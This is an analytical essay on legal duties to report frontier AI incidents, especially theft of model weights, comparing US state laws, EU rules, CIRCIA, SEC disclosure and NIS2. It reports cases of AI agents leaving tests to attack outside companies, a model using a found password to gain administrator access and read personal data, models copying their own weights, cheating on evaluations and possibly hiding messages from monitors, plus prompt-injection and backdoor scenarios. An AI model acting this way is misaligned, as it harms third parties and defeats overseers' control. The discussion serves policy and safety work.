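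The exclusion for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, because it designed the test to elicit attacks on practice targets inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI does not seem to have contemplated an attack on a real company, let alone designed the test to produce one.

Finally, the model's conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties. This seems too generous to the developer. The deception category is the only one that does not require harm, and weighing the absence of harm heavily here would in effect reinstate that requirement. The element concerns what the event demonstrates about future risk. The July incident removed reasonable doubt that a model would leave a test and attack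 an uninvolved company on its own initiative, and an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the routes to catastrophe listed in the statute.

A good argument against a duty to report is that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, and the law cannot have meant developers to report all of them. This argument may fail because an improvement on a benchmark is not deception, so the question of increased consequences would never arise. The case for a duty to report would then be weakest on whether there was deception, and OpenAI probably still had no such duty.

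OpenAI's later technical report, which Arnold and Llerena did not have, slightly strengthens the other side. The agents' unexpected messages in May would look much more like deceptive subversion of monitoring if the agents had hidden them from OpenAI's monitors, but the messages could have been unexpected without being hidden.

If the attack was a critical safety incident, California's 15-day reporting period would have started on 19 July, when OpenAI found signs of an attack in its own systems, or on 20 July, when it connected them with Hugging Face. The report would have been due on 3 or 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, but a public announcement is not a report to the Office of Emergency Services. A 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 23 July.

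California might also have learned of the episode from the summaries that large frontier developers must send the state, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The requirement only covers assessments, so a company that never assesses what an incident means has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting rules of this kind give companies a reason to assess less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessments.

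### The European route

The AI Act's rules for the most powerful models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", apply to more companies than the American laws do. According to Kodama and Chen, they bind every frontier developer that has used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

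Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. It also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

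- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A silent theft of weights does not clearly lead to any of these outcomes. The words "directly or indirectly" help bring the theft within the definition only after someone has used the stolen model to hurt people. Treating a copied file as serious harm to the developer's own property is a strained reading. The definition also refers to the incident or malfunctioning of an AI system, and the thief may have taken the weights from a storage server on which no system was running.

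Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions model theft, accidental leakage and unauthorised releases as dangers that the developer's cybersecurity should guard against. On reporting, it refers to cases where the development or use of a model "causes a serious incident". It therefore seems to treat theft as a matter of protection rather than reporting. A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but does not create duties of its own.

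The five-day deadline comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains what a developer can do to comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter sets four deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, as Kodama and Chen summarise them:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
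| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, or to property or the environment | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Three of the periods match the maximum periods in Article 73 of the Act, which will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The five-day period has no counterpart there. It covers a kind of incident that the Code's drafters added, in which the breach itself counts as the incident, regardless of its consequences.

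In the example above, a signatory that confirmed the theft on 10 March would have until 15 March to tell the AI Office. It would then have to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures, and the signatory must keep the documentation for at least five years. An American regulator would receive much less information, even about an incident that killed someone.

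#### Who signed, and what the Code is worth

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that do not follow it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines suggest that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They can also expect more requests for information.

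If model weights were stolen but none of the harms in Article 3(49) had followed, a signatory to the Code that did not report the theft would be breaking a specific commitment. A company that had not signed could argue that, without such harm, there was no serious incident to report. The Commission could answer that a reporting system that does not cover stolen weights is not an adequate alternative to the Code. I think the wording of the Act favours the company, since a voluntary code cannot enlarge a statutory definition for companies that rejected it, but the company would still be taking a considerable risk by not reporting.

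Signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen wrote that the Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026. The Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first failure to report in any of the three states.

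### Theft without harm on each side of the Atlantic

The two approaches give different answers to most of the hard cases in which nobody has been hurt.

| Event | State laws | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies the weights | No report | Report within 5 days |
| An intruder plants a backdoor in the weights, and staff find it before anyone uses it | No report | Probably within 5 days, as a serious breach |
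| A model openly copies its own weights to an outside server | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A model does the same by deceiving its developer | Report, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Report within 5 days |
| An employee leaves the weights on a public server by mistake | No report | Doubtful unless somebody downloads them |
| Outsiders use a restricted model through its endpoint | No report | Doubtful |
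| A rival distils the model through false accounts | No report | Doubtful |

Under the American laws, a developer whose model evades its control and copies its own weights outside the company need not tell any state unless the model also deceived someone. The Code treats a model's copying of its own weights as an insider threat that signatories must defend against and as exfiltration that they must report.

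The last three rows are doubtful under the Code because they depend on what counts as a "serious cybersecurity breach". An employee's mistake may not be a breach until an outsider exploits it. Distillation uses the endpoint's ordinary answers, so the objections to calling it exfiltration also apply to calling it a breach.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act does not apply to a stolen model it had not yet released. The American laws cover a developer from the moment it starts to train a frontier model, but they require a report only if the theft causes an injury. The theft of a company's newest unreleased model, which may be the most dangerous kind, could therefore go unreported in both the EU and the United States.

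The Commission could reasonably argue that companies must report the theft of an unreleased model. Recital 115 refers to cybersecurity throughout a model's life, and the Code's security commitments apply to models still in development. It would be strange to require a company to protect an unreleased model from theft but not to report a theft. A signatory that has such a model stolen would be unwise to rely on the exception.

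The same exception complicates the Hugging Face case. An attack by a developer's model on another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which OpenAI would have had to report by 24 or 25 July. The exception may have covered OpenAI's unreleased model, but it would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already placed that model on the European market.

Officials in Brussels may therefore learn about a theft at a San Francisco company before any official in California is entitled to. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU with which they have confidentiality arrangements. Without such an arrangement, an American agency might have to wait for the company to report the theft voluntarily.

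### The federal position

No federal statute specifically requires a frontier developer to report an AI incident. Bills before Congress include the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER bill. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days to report an incident, according to PYMNTS. Under the FRONTIER bill, three of the four reporting triggers would apply even if no harm had occurred, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

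In October 2026, the White House demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, which goes further than any of the statutes. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosures about the false police tip and the visa applications. Neither episode injured anyone, and neither appears to fit any of the four categories in the state laws.

A demand of this kind specifies only the deadline, which is one of the six elements of a reporting duty. To comply, a developer also has to know which assets and events are covered, how serious an event must be, whom to tell and what to say. Even the deadline is unclear, because "immediately" could count from the event or from its discovery, which were about ten weeks apart in the Philadelphia case. Any process the administration designs will have to settle these questions before anyone can tell whether a company has complied. To penalise a company for not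 reporting, the administration would also need authority from Congress or some other means of enforcement, such as the terms of federal contracts.

Federal rules could eventually replace much of the state reporting. California, New York and Illinois can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. Developers can then choose to comply with the federal standard instead. New York still requires them to send the state a copy of any federal incident report, according to IRMI. Illinois will accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

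Because guidance documents qualify, a state could in principle designate voluntary federal guidance if the guidance's reporting standards were strict enough. The guidance would then bind any developer that chose it, because under all three laws, failing to meet the chosen federal standard violates state law.

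## General cybersecurity, product and securities law

Under the American frontier AI laws, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt. Older laws may still require a report, because they apply to attacks on a company's computers whether the stolen file is a model or a customer list. The main ones protect critical infrastructure, defence information and investors. The EU has comparable rules for digital services and for products that contain software.

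### Critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but nobody has to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still going on as of 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The final text is not public, so that article's description of the rule's contents should be read as a description of the draft.

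A covered company would have to report an incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. It would also have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours, even if the attack were not otherwise reportable, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). A developer that paid a thief not to publish its weights would probably have to report that payment within 24 hours.

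The incident must "actually" jeopardise an information system, or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. This excludes failed attempts, which the House bill on AI incidents would partly cover. The incident must also be substantial, which according to the National Law Review means that it involves a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on safety, significant disruption of operations or a significant compromise through a third party.

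A developer whose weights are copied loses the confidentiality of what may be its most valuable file, even though the copying disrupts nothing. This loss would be hard to call insubstantial if the file is a complete frontier model, but an old checkpoint is a more doubtful case. The criterion on third parties would help where an intruder gets in through a supplier, as in the second attack on Fireworks AI.

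CISA estimated that the draft would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) explains that an organisation is covered if it operates in one of these sectors and is too large to count as a small business, or if it meets sector-specific criteria, whatever its size. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the draft would cover any large AI developer, although it does not mention AI. A small data supplier or hosting company might not be covered.

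The final rule may be narrower than the draft, which industry and members of Congress criticized as too broad. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says it is unclear how CISA will respond. CISA took further comments at public meetings in June, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats them as possible clues to the final text. If CISA limited the information technology sector to companies that government networks depend on, a developer that sells mainly to consumers could fall outside the rule.

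CISA would be able to issue subpoenas and enforce them in court. Companies would also have to keep records relating to a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That would help investigators, since many companies otherwise delete their logs after 90 days, but logs deleted before a company discovered the theft would still be lost.

### Defence contracts

Many Pentagon contracts contain clause DFARS 252.204-7012. It requires contractors and subcontractors to protect Controlled Unclassified Information (sensitive but unclassified government information) and to report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours of discovering them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, about 72,000 contractors and subcontractors already report under this clause.

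The clause requires a developer that sells to the Pentagon to report an incident only when it affects controlled information, a system that holds it, or the developer's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical. The weights of a commercial model belong to the developer and don't become controlled information just because soldiers use the model.

This could change if the developer fine-tuned the model on controlled documents, because the weights may then contain passages from them. The research on medical notes suggests that a small adapter is no safer in this respect than a whole model. It could also change if the developer stored the weights on the same system as controlled documents. An intruder who breaks in to copy the weights has compromised that system, so the developer has to report the incident even if the documents are untouched. The clause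 covers potential as well as actual harm, and the developer does not have to judge whether the incident is important enough to report.

The government has been preparing a similar duty since 2023 for federal contractors in general to report cyber threats and incidents. It planned to finalise the rule in September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026).

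### Listed companies and materiality

Companies listed on an American stock exchange must publicly disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023. The four-business-day deadline starts when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. According to Free Writings & Perspectives' *SIFMA and other industry groups petition SEC for rescission* (2025), the filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing.

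The rule covers unauthorised events that jeopardise the company's information or the systems it owns or uses, so it includes weights on rented cloud storage. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, which still gives it more freedom than a deadline that runs from discovery. It can also postpone the filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The theft of a frontier model by a foreign state would be an obvious candidate for such a delay.

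An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and no fixed dollar threshold applies. Suppose a thief copies weights that cost Anthropic $5 billion to develop. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company's stock market listing valued it at around $1.5 trillion, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. The development cost is about 0.3 percent of the company's value but 31 percent of its half-year revenue.

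None of these figures measures the actual loss, which depends on whether a rival can use the stolen copy to compete. Nobody may know that for months. The company still has its own copy, and its customers will probably keep paying. But it would be hard to call the theft of Anthropic's newest model immaterial. Anthropic's models are its main source of income, and investors who paid for its technical lead would presumably want to know that somebody else might now have the newest one. Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, would have a better argument for not disclosing the theft of a Gemini model.

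Materiality depends on what matters to investors, so danger to outsiders counts only to the extent that it might affect the company, for example through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. A developer could therefore reasonably find that the theft of a small model that is good at designing toxins was immaterial, even though the police would want to know about it.

#### The campaign to abolish the rule

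The SEC may abolish or narrow Item 1.05. Five banking and securities associations petitioned for its removal in May 2025, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025). Trade associations repeated the request in April 2026, and SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) also asks for matching changes to the rules for foreign companies listed in the United States. The SEC is reviewing its disclosure rules broadly, and A&O Shearman expects some final rules in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

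The associations argue that banks already report incidents confidentially to their regulators, and that public filings reveal to attackers which companies are vulnerable. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (2026) points out that without the rule, regulators would still learn about a material hack but investors would not. An AI developer, however, has no equivalent of a bank regulator to which it must report a silent theft of weights. If the SEC repealed the rule before CIRCIA took effect, such a theft might not have to be reported to any federal body.

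The associations also asked the SEC to at least align its definition of an incident with the "impact-based standards" in the bank regulators' notification rule, according to ABA Banking Journal. That rule requires banks to report an incident that materially disrupts or degrades their operations, or is reasonably likely to. If the SEC adopted the same threshold, a theft that left the developer's service running might no longer count as an incident.

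### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if the term excludes larger groups that also develop frontier models, such as Alphabet and Meta. Item 1.05 therefore applies to Anthropic but not to OpenAI, which remains private, though it is reportedly considering a listing in 2027. If an intruder stole OpenAI's weights from a listed cloud company, the cloud company would have to file only if the incident was material to its own investors.

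A listed company must also describe each year how it manages cybersecurity risks, and investors can sue if its statements are materially misleading. In 2021 the SEC fined the publisher Pearson $1 million for describing a data breach as a hypothetical risk when one had already happened. A developer that knows its weights have been stolen could face similar action if it warns only that hackers "could" steal them. Employees who know about a material theft may not trade the company's shares until the theft becomes public, which gives the company another reason to decide quickly.

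Some of these duties begin before a company's shares trade, because it has to publish a prospectus. Anthropic filed its registration statement, called an S-1, in October 2026, and nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages describe risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that hackers could reach its models, and names states, insiders and people who take jobs under false identities as possible culprits.

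The filing also describes past incidents. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, an error left a test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into outside computer systems during sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model, while trying to complete an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed somebody's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or worked together.

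NDTV says these test failures were previously undisclosed, but that is at least partly doubtful. Anthropic announced in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the S-1 also discusses a misuse case from September 2025, in which Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to try to get into about 30 targets and succeeded in a few.

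Perhaps the most revealing disclosure in the prospectus is that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of the weights. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA, el cual accedió a sistemas* (2026) locates this on page 52 and adds that the company might pause again if it found its security inadequate for new abilities. An incident-reporting law would not have required this disclosure, since nothing had been stolen, but investors needed it because such pauses can delay revenue.

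A prospectus is still a poor substitute for an incident report. A company publishes one when it wants to raise money, which may be months after the incident, and this one did not name the outside organisations that the models had reached.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors. They must report significant incidents to a national authority or a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a public body that helps organisations deal with attacks. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

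The list includes providers of cloud computing services, but not AI developers as such. The directive defines cloud computing services as digital services that give customers on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a scalable and elastic pool of shared computing resources. Fireworks AI, which runs its customers' models for them, fits this definition quite well.

An ordinary inference endpoint is harder to classify. Customers reach the developer's computers remotely and can use more or less capacity as they need it, but they send prompts and receive answers, and do not obviously "administer" any computing resources. The directive's preamble counts software that customers use over the internet as a form of cloud computing, which favours including the endpoint. A developer that has not considered the question should probably do so before it has an incident, because the 24-hour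 deadline leaves little time to settle it afterwards.

The classification matters because the European Commission has adopted more precise thresholds for cloud providers and some other digital businesses. Under its 2024 implementing regulation, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause the theft of the provider's trade secrets, or a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A cloud provider whose secret weights are copied therefore has to report the theft without first assessing its seriousness or waiting for someone to misuse the model. Of the general laws discussed here, this one best covers a theft with no visible effects, but it would not apply to a company that trained the same model and offered no service to outsiders.

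The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, they must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The first report is due within 24 hours and the second within 72 hours. A final report is due one month after the second report for an incident, or 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability. Manufacturers report to a CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform, and must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

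A coding assistant that customers install on their computers is a product under this Act. The model it uses may also be covered if the manufacturer runs it remotely and the assistant cannot work without it. A model that customers reach only through a website or an inference endpoint is generally outside the Act.

Copying weights does not usually make the product less secure, so the Act does not require a report of the theft itself. It would require a report if the thief exploited a vulnerability in the developer's own product to get in. It might also require one if the intruder reached a server that handles users' files, because a severe incident includes one that could weaken the product's protection of sensitive data.

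The Act is more useful for attacks on AI agents. For example, criminals might hide commands in a web page that make an installed coding assistant send them its users' passwords. A manufacturer with reliable evidence that this has happened must report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. A backdoored model that runs malicious code on users' machines would probably be a severe incident. A user jailbreaking an assistant on their own computer does not meet the Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires a malicious actor to exploit the flaw without the system owner's permission.

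#### A single reporting point

A company in Europe may have to report one intrusion to several authorities on different forms. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let the company file one report through an entry point run by ENISA, which would pass the information to the authorities concerned. The proposal covers reports under NIS2, the GDPR and three other laws, on electronic identification, the resilience of financial companies and the resilience of critical organisations.

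Neither the proposal nor the Council's version with national entry points is law yet, and neither would make the theft of weights reportable where it is not reportable today. An entry point would change where a company sends its report, but each law would still determine whether the company has to report. A developer unsure whether its endpoint is a cloud service would still have to resolve that question.

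### Trade secrets and export controls

American and EU trade-secret laws protect information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Closed weights fit this definition well. These laws exist to protect the owner, so they do not require the owner to report a theft. They also do not prevent a report, since a company can inform an authority in confidence without making the weights public.

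In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Even a working licence rule would be a poor way to learn about thefts, because a company whose weights are stolen has not chosen to export them. Companies can voluntarily report their own export violations to the department and may receive lighter penalties for doing so.

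### A silent theft under all of these laws

In the theft from the previous section, an intruder copies a frontier model's weights, worth billions of dollars, on 1 March 2027, and investigators confirm it on Wednesday 10 March. The intruder touches no personal data, so the GDPR's breach duties probably do not arise, and the service never goes down. Suppose also that the developer is listed on Nasdaq, sells access to its endpoint in the EU, and keeps the Pentagon's information on a separate system, and that CIRCIA's final rule is in force and resembles the draft.

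| Law | Must the developer report? | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Yes, if the loss of confidentiality is substantial, as it probably is | 13 March |
| Defence contract clause | No | None |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Yes, if the company judges the theft material | Four business days after that judgement |
| NIS2 | Yes, if the endpoint is a cloud computing service | 11 March |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, unless the intruder exploited a flaw in a product or endangered users' data | 11 March, if it applies |
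| Trade-secret law and export controls | No | None |

The SEC deadline is the only one the developer can influence. If the developer decides on Friday 12 March that the theft is material, it must file by Thursday 18 March. If it takes until 31 March to decide, it has until 6 April, as long as the delay was reasonable. Anyone who bought shares in the meantime would not have known about the theft, although CISA and a European authority might have known for weeks.

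The filing would also be the only public notice. It could be short, because the SEC does not require technical details that would hinder the company's response. An outsider might learn that the company had lost "certain proprietary model information" without learning which model or what it could do. CISA would receive more detail and could use it to warn other developers, though CIRCIA would not require the company to warn them itself.

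Small changes to the facts would change what must be reported. If the weights had been on the same system as the Pentagon's information, the defence clause would require a report by 13 March, and nobody would have to decide whether the theft was substantial or material. If the developer were private, there would be no SEC filing, and the public might never hear about the theft.

American reporting duties are even weaker as of December 2026, because CIRCIA's rule is not yet in force. A private American developer that discovers a silent theft this month does not have to report it under any of the general American laws described here, unless the intruder reached defence information. If the developer sells its models in Europe, it may have to report the theft there within 24 hours under NIS2, or within five days if it signed the Code of Practice.

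## Should reporting wait for harm?

If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the American state laws don't require a report. Developers that signed the European Code of Practice must report it within five days, and at least two bills before Congress would also require a report whether or not harm has occurred. The large developers' industry body wants narrower duties, with voluntary sharing for events that fall short of a serious incident.

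### The case for reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena argue that a law covering only massive damage or loss of life tells the government and the public nothing they would not find out anyway. They want developers to report at least model theft and loss of control, even when no harm has followed. Applied to stolen weights, the argument runs as follows:

- Reports exist to tell governments what they do not know.
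- Governments find out about mass harm without a report.
- Harm from stolen weights comes late, happens out of the developer's sight and is often impossible to trace to the theft.
- A law that waits for harm therefore defeats its own purpose.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care, and distinguishes two aims, learning from incidents and holding companies to account. A law meant only to punish could sensibly wait for harm. That argument is weaker for the state frontier laws, because they keep developers' reports confidential and remove company names from the annual summaries, which suits learning much better than punishment.

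Reporting can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because firms gave up unsafe practices. A duty to report every theft might likewise give AI developers another reason to prevent thefts, though this is a guess because the study was not about AI.

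An early report is worth little unless somebody can act on it. A government that learns that model weights have been stolen could ask hosting companies to look for the copy, warn hospitals and power companies about what the model can do, and tell other developers how the thief got in. A state emergency office without AI specialists might do none of this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that setting up a way to receive reports does not create the capacity to act on them.

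Governments would notice 50 deaths, but they might not notice that an AI model had contributed. If the killers had used the developer's own endpoint, the developer could find the connection in its logs, and a report after the event would still be informative. Arnold and Llerena's claim is therefore slightly too strong as a general rule. It is more accurate for stolen weights. The developer has no logs from a copy running on somebody else's machines, so it would probably learn about the harm from the police or the news and have nothing new to report to the government.

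Harm from stolen weights would not necessarily come late. A thief could use the model in an attack the same day, and no reporting deadline would prevent that, though a report might help prevent a second attack. There is better evidence that the harm would be hard to trace. Hugging Face had detailed records of the July attack on its servers but could not tell which model the agents ran on until OpenAI worked it out from its own systems. If the agents had run on a stolen copy, only the thief could have identified the model that way.

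Suppose developers discover 20 thefts of frontier models over several years. Criminals use five of the copies to injure people, and investigators trace one of the five cases to a stolen model. If developers had to report only thefts known to have led to injury, the authorities would receive one report, after the injury. Requiring a report whenever a theft is discovered would give them all 20, including the five that led to injuries, while they could still prepare. The other 15 reports seem like little extra work if a first report is a few paragraphs long.

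Some laws already require reporting before any harm occurs. California's breach statute has no harm threshold, so a business must tell people that someone has taken their data even if nobody has misused it. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must report a theft or loss immediately, whether or not anyone has fallen ill. A stolen model is more like a stolen pathogen than a stolen customer record, because it mainly endangers people who have no connection to its owner.

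### What could replace the harm threshold

A law can drop the harm requirement and still exclude unimportant events, for example by covering only models that an agency designates as dangerous. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a U.S. House bill, would do this. Under such a law, no one would have to report the theft of a film-recommendation model.

Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test, under which companies would report the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. The test follows directly from the purpose of reporting, but a company would have to guess what would surprise an agency, and two honest companies could guess differently. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency refine the list by regulation and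 drop kinds of events it has come to understand.

Another approach is to base the reporting threshold on the developer's own safety claims. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, arguing with evidence that the model does not pose national security risks. Any event that weakens one of the case's claims would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours of discovery.

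Suppose a developer claims in its case that its model cannot help amateurs hack a power station, because the endpoint blocks such requests. If someone steals the weights, that claim immediately stops holding, whatever the thief does next. A failed attempt might also weaken the claim if it revealed a flaw in the defences. The disadvantage is that a developer could have fewer incidents by making fewer or vaguer claims, unless the government checks the document. Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly released models, although the same method could in principle cover models that a developer uses only internally.

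A simple rule is probably enough for stolen weights, because unauthorised copying of a designated model is easier to recognise than an event that changes a government's understanding of risk. The broader tests are more useful for agents' behaviour, where nobody can yet list everything that might go wrong.

### Too many reports, or reports of the wrong things

Harmless events greatly outnumber harmful ones in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. They also cite an estimate that near-misses can be 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI is similar, an agency that asks for reports of every event could receive hundreds for every serious one. The Frontier Model Forum fears that so many reports would hide the ones that require action.

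This objection is weak against a duty to report stolen weights. RAND counted one or perhaps two irreversible leaks of leading models up to 2024. Even if the true number of thefts is many times higher, an agency could read a report on each one.

Rules that cover models' behaviour could produce a very large number of reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover behaviour that suggests a model is trying to deceive its evaluators or get around safeguards. Arnold and Llerena mention that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The bill excludes behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, but a test of programming skill is not designed to elicit cheating. A literal reading of the bill might therefore require a report every time a designated model faked an answer.

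The usual remedy is a two-tier system in which developers report each theft or serious loss of control separately and summarise common, minor events periodically. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for many events involving unreleased models, and would let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports.

Summaries arrive late. OpenAI's agents communicated in unexpected ways in May 2026 and caused an internal outage in early July, before they attacked Hugging Face. A summary for April to June would have covered the messages but not the outage, and it might not have reached an agency before the attack. A company also has to recognise that an event is serious before it can put it in the right tier, and these events looked less serious in May than they do now.

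Short deadlines can also produce bad reports. The Forum points out that a deadline based on the assumption that the company has already found the root cause will lead to premature and unreliable accounts. A brief notice followed by a later analysis is better, and Arnold and Llerena recommend this where a full report would interfere with stopping the incident. The agency still has to decide whether to warn anyone based on a brief notice that may be wrong. Fireworks AI's customers had to rely on its early assurances for a month.

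### Definitions that companies can argue with

A vague definition lets a reluctant company avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe a case in which the US road-safety regulator's rules were unclear about which defect documents car manufacturers had to hand over. The manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered requests misleadingly and claimed that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

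A precisely worded rule can also fail if it contains the wrong exception. Kesari found that where state laws exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumers' complaints about data breaches fell 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. A rule for model weights might have a similar loophole if it exempted encrypted files even when the intruder had the key.

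Requiring harm doesn't make definitions clearer. Under a "results in death" test, a company and its lawyers have to argue about causation, possibly years later and without the necessary evidence. Whether somebody copied a file without permission is a much simpler question, even though the logs may not show the answer. Vagueness is a serious problem for attempts and near-misses, because someone has to judge the likelihood of an event that never happened. The AI Incident Reporting Act's "credible prospect" test for attempts has this problem, since two developers could assess the same intruder differently.

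The Forum asks for definitions specific enough for companies to apply consistently, and wants the companies that must report to help write them. This is reasonable because their engineers know which events are common, but the companies also have an interest in keeping the list of reportable events short.

### Reports in the hands of attackers

A collection of incident reports would be valuable to a thief because it could reveal which developers have weak defences and how earlier intruders got past them, perhaps before anyone had fixed the problem. Wei and Heim likewise note that sharing information about security vulnerabilities is risky, although people need to share information about safety hazards to learn from them.

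Even with a secure reporting channel, it would be difficult to keep a theft secret under the AI Incident Reporting Act, because members of Congress, their staff and several agencies could learn of it. The bill would exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests and require Commerce to establish procedures for protecting sensitive information. But it would also require Commerce to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report that presents an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days about any supplemental report, in which a developer adds information to an earlier one.

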